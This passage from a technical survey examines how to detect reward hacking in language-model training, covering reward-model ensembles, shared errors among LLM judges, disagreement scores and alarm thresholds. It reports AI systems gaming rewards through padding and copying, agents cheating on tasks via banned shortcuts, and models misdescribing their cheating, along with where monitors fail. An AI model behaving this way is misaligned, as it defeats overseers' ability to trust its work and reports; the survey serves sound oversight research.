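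To test whether the disagreement itself was at fault, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a known model, so they could calculate each prediction's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the copies were too alike because all of them came from a single pretrained model. They suggested that several smaller models, each pretrained separately, might estimate uncertainty better than one large one.

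#### Evidence that ensembles help

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got much better results from ensembles that also shared a pretrained model. Overoptimization here means that the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. To avoid the expense of human labels, they measured true quality with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. This model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and they trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each ensemble consisted of five smaller models that differed only in the random initialization of the final layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate the usual disagreement among human annotators.

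They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for variance. Suppose four models score a response 3 and the fifth scores it −2. The mean is 2, which still makes the response attractive. The lowest score is −2. The variance is 4, so with a penalty weight of 0.5 the combined score is 0.

In one set of experiments, the policy wrote up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and an ensemble of reward models picked the best. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalizing variance prevented overoptimization completely, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a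 weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

When the policy was trained with reinforcement learning to maximize the ensemble's mean score, the ensemble's variance almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. The policy was moving towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, so their disagreement could serve as an alarm. When the training reward included a penalty for variance, the variance grew by only about 20% with noisy labels. A team that penalizes disagreement during training therefore loses much of this signal and needs a different judge for monitoring.

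Later work reduced the computing resources the ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three final layers on one shared network and found that this worked about as well as three separate reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten final layers on one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

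These results may be too favorable, because in Coste's experiments the gold model that defined true quality also produced the labels. The clean labels were therefore right by definition, and the mistakes in the noisy ones were random. Human labels can contain systematic mistakes, which every member of an ensemble can learn.

#### Evidence that ensembles share their flaws

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human-labeled data and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue,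 and writing news summaries that agree with the source.

On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. This was true for both Reddit summaries and dialogues, at every model size. Some of the responses they disagreed on may have been nearly equal in quality, but models with a different pretraining seed also gave the picks clearly lower scores than models with the same seed did, so the picks' high scores were partly specific to one pretraining run.

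Reinforcement learning widened these differences. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries for each prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. It was also lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. This helps with monitoring, because two scorers that agreed on ordinary responses came to disagree as the policy adapted to one of them.

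Eisenstein and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues that resembles checking a policy with a held-out judge. Bai's team trained two reward models on separate portions of the preference data, one to train the policy and one to measure the result. Both scores improved, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two reward models shared the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues think the gap may have understated the reward hacking.

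Ensembles of five did improve the responses. When the largest reward models picked Reddit summaries, the picks beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time with five pretraining seeds, 87.3% with five fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% with a single reward model. But some flaws appeared in every member, so the ensemble rewarded them too:

- In the dialogues, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50% for the ensemble and three of its members, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
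- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

The preference data slightly favored longer summaries and copying, and training amplified both. The lists are harder to explain this way because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so replacing the preference data might not have prevented them.

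Eisenstein and colleagues think the ensemble members agreed because they all extrapolated the same way. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but too little about cases far from their training data. Suppose, for example, that the training answers have one to three sentences, and five reward models learn to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points per sentence. On those answers the bonus is at most 0.36 points and matters little. If the policy then pads an answer with 20 useless sentences that lower its true quality by one point, the models add between 1.6 and 2.4 points for them. Even the smallest bonus exceeds the loss, so all five models score the padded answer higher.

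The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that ensembles improve on a single reward model and that disagreement among members grows when a policy exploits one member's mistakes. Coste's setup left little room for mistakes shared by all members, while Eisenstein's human-labeled data allowed them. A second reward model is therefore a reasonable detector of errors peculiar to the training reward, but it can miss the most predictable kinds of reward hacking, such as padding.

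### How far public reward models differ

Eisenstein's pretraining runs all drew on the same collection of web text. Public reward models come from companies that use different text and methods, so they might differ more. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them, built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma) as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word.

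The rankings of all ten models were positively correlated but varied considerably. For example, of two models from the same developer, the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one based on Llama preferred "freedom" and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard ranked the words more similarly. Position and base model together accounted for 80% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were, and position was by far the stronger factor.

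Despite these differences, the models shared some errors. When asked about the best thing ever, all ten tended to score more common English words higher. Part of this was legitimate, because positive words are common, and the effect remained clear in only two models after the researchers allowed for sentiment. For the *worst* thing ever, however, it remained in eight after the same adjustment. One-word answers are also unlike most responses a policy writes, so the exact amount of disagreement may differ in ordinary use.

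*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examines the role of the base model by training reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Other runs needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially, and a pair of public reward models trained by a different method still showed a large difference after more than 630,000.

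A judge with a different base model from the policy's should therefore avoid some of the policy's inherited leanings. But it also has leanings of its own, so the two will disagree to some extent even when nothing is wrong, and an alarm has to allow for that.

### Correlated errors among language models

A prompted language model is a natural alternative because it need not have been trained on the comparisons that shaped the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues used two automatic evaluators: a large T5 reward model fine-tuned on the same preference data as the training reward models, and Google's PaLM 2, which was only prompted. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2. The fine-tuned evaluator had apparently scored some policies too high because it shared errors with the reward models used to train them.

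But language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
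| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. A different brand name is therefore weak evidence that a judge's errors are independent of the policy's.

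#### Judges that favor similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested what such similarity does to a judge's verdicts. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

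In the earlier example of a policy that is wrong on 20% of pairs and a judge that is wrong on 25%, the expected agreement is 65%. With independent errors, κ is 0. With overlapping errors, the two agree on 85% of pairs, and κ is (0.85 − 0.65)/0.35, or about 0.57. Goel and colleagues use a version that also accounts for the models' probabilities and which wrong answer each one favors.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-form answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. When the researchers held the accuracy of the judged model constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the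 judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was nevertheless more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

If the same holds for a monitored policy, a judge similar to it will raise too few alarms. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar errors. They did not establish that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

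#### What a panel of judges is worth

Using several judges might seem to solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much it helps with nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the right answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

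k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, a task closer to judging a policy, they were worth 2.0. The panel was right on 92.7% of those pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%, though a team would need labeled data to know which judge is best. When all nine judges agreed in the main test, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent errors would have predicted about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

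Two other measurements from 2026 are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and *SynthAVE* reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6.

The studies differ on whether choosing judges from different families helps. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a comparable difference on one preference dataset, but its judges together still provided only as much evidence there as 3.4 independent judges would. A different family seems worth choosing when it costs nothing extra, but most of the correlation remains.

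The table applies the identity for shared error to one policy and one judge. As before, the policy is wrong on 20 of 100 pairs and the judge on 25. The two correlations come from *SynthAVE*. The table assumes that a policy and a judge share errors as much as two judges do, which no study has checked directly.

| Error correlation | Policy errors that cause disagreement | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
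| 0 (independent) | 15 of 20 | 20 |
| 0.34 (different families) | 9 of 20 | 14 |
| 0.53 (same family) | 6 of 20 | 11 |

Replacing a judge from the policy's own model family with one from another family raises the number of detected errors from 6 to 9. A judge whose errors were independent of the policy's would detect 15, which is a reason to consider judges that aren't language models.

### Comparing the candidates

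| Judge | Independence from the policy | Cost | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward model | None at the optimum | One pass through a network per response | Cannot reveal its own flaws |
| Separate reward model | Better with different preference data and a different base model | One pass through a network per response | About 70% accuracy on familiar human comparisons in Eisenstein's experiments |
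| Prompted language model | Free of the training comparisons, but has errors common to language models | One or more written verdicts per comparison | Depends on whether it could answer the question itself |
| Rule-based checker | High, unless training used the same check | Usually low to run, sometimes high to write | Very reliable on what it checks, silent on everything else |
| Person | High, unless the same shortcuts influenced the training labels | Minutes of work per comparison | Varies with time and expertise |

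A separate reward model takes little enough compute that a team can use it to score every response. The team would get the most independence by training it on new comparisons and starting from a base model with different pretraining. The accuracy of about 70% understates how good reward models are, because the human labels they are tested against are noisy. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%.

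A prompted model takes more compute, especially with precautions against erratic verdicts. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled eight verdicts for each order of the two responses, or 16 per comparison. They used this method only on policies trained with their largest reward models. But a team can change a prompted judge's instructions without collecting new data. For example, if the team suspects that the judge would miss padding when asked about general quality, it can ask about padding specifically.

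Rule-based checkers fail in different ways from learned judges. A confident tone doesn't affect the result of a unit test, and a word counter would have caught the doubling in length of Eisenstein's summaries, which the reward models scored favorably. Such checks cover only what someone thought to specify. They also lose their independence once they become the training reward. A policy trained to pass a set of tests may learn to exploit gaps in them, so a monitor would need tests that weren't used in training.

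Human judges are the most expensive option. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take over four years of full-time work. But people's errors seem less correlated with one another than language models' errors are. In Kohli's data, groups of ten annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the panel of models. That estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, and the test's correct answers also came from people, which probably helped the annotators.

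Human judgment may not be independent of the policy either, since policies are often trained on human judgments. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which a summarizer trained on 60,000 human comparisons merely copied the opening sentences of articles. The researchers explained that annotators under time pressure had preferred copied sentences because they could quickly recognize them as accurate. Annotators who checked that policy under the same pressure would probably have approved of the copying. They would need more time, different instructions or more expertise to judge it independently.

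#### The cost of a weak judge

The judge must also be accurate. A judge that chose at random would be independent of the policy but would disagree with it half the time. A weak judge likewise disagrees often because it is often wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they had language models grade other models against the judge's own answers. Each judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it had made a mistake.

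The cost grows as the policy improves. Take a policy that is wrong on 10 of 100 pairs and three hypothetical judges:

| Judge | Judge's error rate | Error correlation | Policy errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but similar | 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Weak but less similar | 25% | 0.2 | 4.9 | 19.9 |
| Strong and independent | 10% | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The weak judge catches barely more errors than the strong but similar one and raises more than four times as many false alarms, so its greater independence does not make up for its lower accuracy. The third judge is clearly the best, but the findings of Kim's and Goel's teams suggest that such a judge is hard to find among language models, whose errors become more alike as the models become more accurate. It is most realistic for tasks with a reliable mechanical check.

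Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction using human labels can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. The proof concerns estimates of a model's overall accuracy, so it does not rule out using a weaker judge to find individual suspicious responses.

Before choosing a judge, a team can measure both the error rate and the error correlation by having people label a sample of the policy's responses. The sample should come from the current policy, because Eisenstein's reward models agreed less as the policy changed. Kohli's estimates for the whole panel settled after about 200 items, which would take about 17 hours to label at five minutes each. A single policy and judge would need more items, since Kohli's figure averages over 36 pairs of judges and a good policy makes few errors in a sample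 of 200.

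## Measuring disagreement and setting an alarm threshold

Subtracting one score from the other is a poor way to measure how far a policy and a judge differ. In the trafficking case, the difference of about 260 is nearly all log-probability, and it would hardly have changed if the judge had given the answer a high score. Each scorer's numbers can also include a constant that varies from prompt to prompt. A usable disagreement score has to deal with both problems.

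### A gap for each response

Liu and colleagues, who published the trafficking case, standardize both scores within each prompt. Their Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) is

PACS(x, y) = | (r(x, y) − μ_r) / σ_r − (log π(y|x) − μ_π) / σ_π |

where r is the judge's score, μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores over the responses to prompt x, and μ_π and σ_π are the same for the policy's log-probabilities. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's constant. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both scorers on a scale where 1 means one standard deviation above the average for that prompt. Nobody can list every possible response, so Liu and colleagues estimate these quantities from a sample, which had eight responses per prompt in their main experiments.

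The score uses the plain log-probability. It can use the log-ratio instead, which makes it a comparison between the judge and the implied reward. β does not affect this version of the score, because it scales the implied rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor.

Suppose four responses have log-ratios of 12, 8, 4 and 0, and the judge scores them −1, 2, 1 and 0. The log-ratios have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.47, and the judge's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. These are population standard deviations, which divide by four rather than three.

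| Response | Log-ratio | Judge's score | Policy, standardized | Judge, standardized | Policy minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −1 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.89 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 | −0.45 | −0.89 |

PACS is the absolute value of the last column, so it is 2.68 for response 1 and 0.89 for each of the others. The three smaller gaps are by-products of the large one. Without response 1, the log-ratios are 8, 4 and 0 and the judge's scores are 2, 1 and 0. These standardize to identical values, so all three gaps become zero. The signed gaps for a prompt always add up to zero, so a large gap in one direction must be balanced by gaps in the other.

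Standardizing also discards how far apart the scores are. Judge scores of −0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would give the same gaps, even though the judge would have rated the responses almost equally. A monitor can avoid the resulting false alarms by skipping prompts on which the judge's scores barely vary.

Scores of −11, −8, −9 and −10 would give the same gaps. If the policy cheats in every response to a prompt, the standardized scores show only which cheats the judge scores higher. One remedy is to add a response from another source, such as an answer a person has approved. The problem becomes visible if the judge scores that response far above the policy's own and the policy gives it a low log-ratio.

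### The direction of the gap

PACS uses an absolute value, so it doesn't show which scorer favors the response. A positive gap in the last column of the table means the policy favors a response that the judge rejects, as in the trafficking case. If the judge is right, users are likely to receive bad responses. A negative gap means the judge favors a response that the policy makes relatively unlikely.

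Liu and colleagues give two examples of the negative kind, both from the same safety experiment. In the first, a user wrote that his violence towards others was escalating and asked how to hide it from the police. The policy assigned a low log-probability (−462) to a response that advised him to stop, and the judge correctly scored it high (3.48). In the second, a user asked how to conceal the disposal of toxic chemicals. The policy also assigned a low log-probability (−412.3) to a response that recommended an inconspicuous spot and told the user to get rid of identifying evidence, but the judge scored this response even higher (3.91). Neither model had been trained on environmental harm.

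Negative gaps are less urgent for a team that is only monitoring a finished policy, because the policy seldom produces those responses. They may still show that the policy avoids good answers, for instance by refusing harmless requests. But if the team plans to train the policy on the judge's scores, the chemical example becomes the most worrying of the four, since training would make that advice more likely. It makes sense to keep the gap's sign and set a separate threshold for each direction.

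The team cannot tell from the sign of the gap which scorer is wrong. The gap was also positive in the recruitment case, where the judge was mistaken.

### Scores for a whole prompt

A monitor may also need one number for all the responses to a prompt. Liu and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, which goes through every pair of responses and counts how many the two scorers put in the same order (C) and how many in opposite orders (D):

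τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

In the example, the policy and the judge disagree on the three pairs that include response 1 and agree on the other three, so τ is 0. The paper calls τ a distance, but it rises with agreement, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. An alarm for disagreement therefore has to go off when τ is low.

Kendall's τ uses only the order of the responses. Differences of scale cannot distort it, but it gives a narrow preference as much weight as a strong one. Averaging the standardized gaps keeps some of that information. The root-mean-square gap over a prompt's responses is

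√(2(1 − r))

where r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of scores. Here r is −0.2 and the root-mean-square gap is 1.55. Two unrelated scorers have an r of about 0, so they typically give about 1.41.

Liu and colleagues flag a prompt if its τ is below one threshold and its average PACS is above another. On safety data, they tried PACS thresholds of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The relation above implies that average PACS can reach 1.6 only if r is −0.28 or lower, so at the highest threshold they selected prompts on which the policy and the judge tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

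#### Differences between margins

For a single pair of responses, one can subtract the judge's margin from the implied margin:

β × [log-ratio(y₁) − log-ratio(y₂)] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]

The prompt's constants cancel, but the difference in scale remains. For responses 1 and 2 in the example, the judge's margin is −3. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the implied margin from 0.4 to 2 and the gap from 3.4 to 5. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that for a closely related measure, the ranking of pairs depends only on the explicit reward model as β approaches zero and only on the policy as β grows very large.

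A team could make the two scorers' margins comparable by rescaling each scorer so that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a held-out set of human choices as well as possible. A given margin would then represent the same strength of preference for either scorer. This rescaling also preserves the difference between prompts where the judge's margins are close to zero and prompts where they are large, which standardizing within each prompt would remove.

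#### Ensembles and whole reward functions

With K judges instead of one, the usual measure is the standard deviation of their scores for a response:

s(x, y) = √( Σ (r_k(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / K )

Here r_k is the score from judge k and r̄ is the average. Differences between the reward models' prompt constants would inflate this spread, so subtracting each model's prompt average first is safer. Like PACS, s has no sign. If the policy and one judge are the only two scorers and both are standardized, s is half of PACS, or 1.34 for response 1.

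Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have developed ways to measure the distance between entire reward functions. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, explain that comparing the parameters of two reward functions is misleading because very different parameters can produce the same behavior. One alternative is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes differences between the rewards that could not change which policy is best, then computes √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between what remains. For the standardized scores of the four responses, this formula gives 0.77, exactly half the root-mean-square gap.

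Ellis and colleagues used EPIC and similar measures to choose which questions to ask people when learning a reward function. They stress that the comparison should use cases like those where the reward function will be used. If a robot learns its reward in simulation but will work in a real home, the cases should come from the home. For a language model, agreement on benchmark questions is likewise weak evidence of agreement on customers' requests.

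### Length and sample size

The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so longer responses tend to have more extreme values. If training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a 100-token response would have a log-ratio of 2 and a 500-token response would have a log-ratio of 10, even though training favored each token equally. Some methods therefore divide by length. SimPO, a variant of DPO that Huang and colleagues also tested, defines its implied reward as β times the log-probability divided by the number of tokens.

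Dividing by the number of tokens can greatly change the result. Suppose response 1 in the example has 300 tokens and the others have 100 each. The log-ratios per token are then 0.04, 0.08, 0.04 and 0. The gap for response 1 falls from 2.68 to 1.34, and τ rises from 0 to 0.5 because response 2 now tops both rankings.

Dividing by length is an improvement if response 1 is long because the question needed a long answer, since the original gap was then partly an artifact. But padding is one of the most common forms of reward hacking, and if the policy has learned to pad, dividing by length removes part of the evidence. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) reports that its method for choosing training data, which relies on implied margins, works with or without length normalization. That result is reassuring for data selection but is weak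 evidence about an alarm for padding. A cautious monitor would compute the gap both ways and record length separately.

With few responses per prompt, two unrelated rankings can look similar or opposed by chance. If the rankings are unrelated and have no ties, the standard deviation of τ is √(2(2N + 5) / (9N(N − 1))), where N is the number of responses per prompt. The table shows the effect on a single prompt and on the average over many prompts, for a total of 4,000 scored responses.

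| Responses per prompt | Pairs | Standard deviation of τ for one prompt | Number of prompts | Standard error of the average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.49 | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.29 | 500 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.19 | 250 | 0.012 |

Eight responses are too few to judge a single prompt by its τ, since unrelated rankings will often give 0.3 or −0.3, but they are plenty for estimating the average τ across prompts. If the total number of responses is fixed, going from eight to sixteen per prompt hardly reduces the error in that average, and it halves the number of prompts, which makes it easier to miss a policy that misbehaves only on certain subjects.

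PACS also depends on N. With population standard deviations, the largest possible gap for one response is 2√(N − 1), which is 3.46 for four responses and 5.29 for eight. A gap of 2.68 is close to the maximum for the example's four responses but only about half the maximum for eight, so a threshold chosen for one N should not be reused for another.

### What counts as normal

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained small models with DPO on part of UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored responses to varied prompts. They computed the implied margin for every pair and plotted it against the margin from an external reward model. The correlation was weak. Pairs with a large positive implied margin had widely varying external margins, some strongly negative. The same pattern appeared in other datasets.

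Random noise in the implied margins is unlikely to be the main cause, because the margins from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model correlated strongly with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The correlation does not prove that the implied margins were right, because the two models come from the same family. Both margins are also sums over the tokens of the same responses, so differences in length alone would push them in the same direction.

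Deng and colleagues also found substantial disagreement between two external reward models with similar scores on RewardBench. For each prompt, they took the pair of responses with the largest margin under one reward model, and many of these pairs were ambiguous under the other.

A gap is more surprising when the two scorers usually agree closely. If their scores are normally uncorrelated, signed gaps have a standard deviation of 1.41, so a gap of 2.68 is 1.9 standard deviations from zero, which is fairly ordinary. If the usual correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.63 and the same gap is 4.2 standard deviations from zero. Deng's results suggest that the weaker correlation is the more realistic assumption for a general-purpose chat model.

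#### Rival explanations of a gap

Most researchers who have measured these gaps wanted to choose training data, and they have interpreted the gaps in quite different ways. Liu and colleagues take a large conflict as a reason to ask a person. Deng and colleagues take it as a sign of noise and give such pairs low priority. They convert each margin to a probability between 0 and 1 that the recorded preference is correct, and combine the probabilities p₁ and p₂ from the two sources with

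p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback with the highest combined probability improved results on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with training on all of it. The formula works for selecting training data but would make a poor alarm. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, as do 0.5 and 0.5, so a combined value of 0.5 could mean either a sharp conflict or two undecided scorers.

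Huang and colleagues interpret the gap as room for useful training. If the reward model strongly prefers one response and the policy's implied rewards for the two are nearly equal, the policy still has something to learn from that pair. Their measure of this "alignment potential" is

|reward model's margin| − |implied margin|

Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest values did better than models trained on pairs chosen by either margin alone. On this interpretation, a large gap may mean only that training is unfinished.

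Huang and colleagues use absolute values because the plain difference can give a high score to a pair that the reward model ranks incorrectly. In one pair, the reward model preferred the first response by 6.2, while the policy preferred the second, which was correct, by 5.5. The plain difference was 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset average, which would have made the pair look like excellent training material. With absolute values, the pair scores 0.7, below that measure's average of about 1.3.

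To see whether this was typical, they had GPT-4 re-judge the top 10% of pairs by each measure. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model much less often on the pairs chosen by the plain difference, which suggests that the most extreme contradictions contained an unusually large share of the reward model's mistakes. This isn't conclusive, because GPT-4 can share errors with either scorer, but it is a reason not to assume that the policy is at fault when the gap is very large.

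The size of a gap is not enough to determine which explanation is right, so an alarm should respond to a departure from a measured baseline rather than to disagreement itself. Each broad type of prompt should have its own baseline, because Razin's experiments showed that the implied reward's accuracy varies so much between them.

The baseline should also come from a version of the policy that people have checked, and it should stay fixed when the policy changes. If a team measured a new baseline for each version, disagreement with the judge could keep growing without setting off the alarm, because no single increase would look unusual.

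### Setting a threshold from trusted data

A simple way to set an alarm threshold is to use a quantile of the baseline scores. The team collects prompts and responses that people have checked and found acceptable, computes the disagreement score for each pair, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the scores, say 5%, is above it. If new acceptable responses resemble the checked ones, about 5% of them will set off the alarm.

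Qi and colleagues also use a quantile threshold, but for choosing training data. They rank preference pairs by implied margin and keep the lowest 10% or so, because they argue that a model learns most from pairs whose responses it can barely tell apart. They compute the quantile from the same data they select from, so it always selects the same share. An alarm built this way would flag about 10% of responses however often the policy cheated. The quantile for an alarm has to come from trusted data and stay fixed as new data arrive.

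The amount of trusted data limits how precisely false alarms can be controlled. Suppose a team has 1,999 trusted prompts, each with one disagreement score, and uses the 100th-highest score as the threshold. A new acceptable case drawn in the same way has a 100 in 2,000 chance, or 5%, of exceeding it. The actual false-alarm rate for a threshold set from a particular sample will usually be within one percentage point of 5%. With only 199 prompts and the 10th-highest score, the expected rate is still 5%, but the actual rate could easily be 2% or 8%. Several responses to one prompt do not count as separate cases, because they share a mean and a standard deviation.

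Some scores are also too coarse for an exact threshold. With eight responses and no ties, τ can take only 29 different values, so many prompts will share the value at the threshold. The nearest achievable rate might then be 4% or 7%.

The trusted data must be free of failures. Suppose 3% of the trusted cases are undetected cheats, and all of them have higher disagreement scores than the honest cases. The top 5% then consists of these cheats and the highest-scoring honest cases, which make up the other 2%. The alarm goes off on only about 2% of honest responses, but it will also miss milder cheating because the threshold is higher than intended. If 6% of the trusted cases are cheats, the threshold falls among the cheats' scores, and the alarm would miss one in six cheats of the same kind.

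A team also cannot use trusted data to estimate how many failures the alarm will catch, because the data contain none. For that, the team needs known failures from past incidents or from models it has deliberately trained to misbehave.

### When failures are rare

Even an alarm with good detection and few false alarms can be wrong most of the time. The share of alarms that are correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

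where p is the share of runs in which the policy cheats, s is the share of cheating runs that the alarm catches, and f is the share of honest runs that set it off. A run here is one attempt at a task. Take s = 80% and f = 5%. These are assumed values, since nobody has measured them for an alarm of this kind on a deployed model.

Measured rates of cheating vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, the latter according to a Chinese news report on the same tests, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute counted banned or out-of-scope shortcuts in tests of hacking ability. It ran each model 475 times, and Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1% of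 runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Alarms per 10,000 runs | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 560 | 64 | 11% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 9.1% | 1,183 | 728 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 1,558 | 1,128 | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 4,318 | 4,072 | 94% |

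When the same alarm fires, it is nearly always correct for Grok 4.7 but usually wrong for GPT-6.2 Astra. A team that tested its alarm on a model that often cheats would greatly overestimate how well it would perform on one that cheats less often.

An alarm can be useful even if only 11% of the runs it flags are cheats. Reviewers who checked only the 560 flagged runs would find 64 of the 80 cheats. At five minutes a run, that would take about 47 hours, compared with 833 hours to check all 10,000. Asking the policy whether it cheated would be faster but unreliable. When the AI Security Institute asked models about their attempted cheating, their answers described it as wrong less than half the time.

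Reducing false alarms improves the share of alarms that are correct more than catching additional cheats does. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, raising the detection rate s from 80% to 100% would increase that share only from 11% to 14%, while lowering the false-alarm rate f from 5% to 0.5% would increase it to 56%. A higher threshold lowers both f and s, but this can be worthwhile. With s = 60% and f = 0.5%, 49% of alarms would be correct. However, more cheating would go undetected, which may be unacceptable if a single failure could do serious harm.

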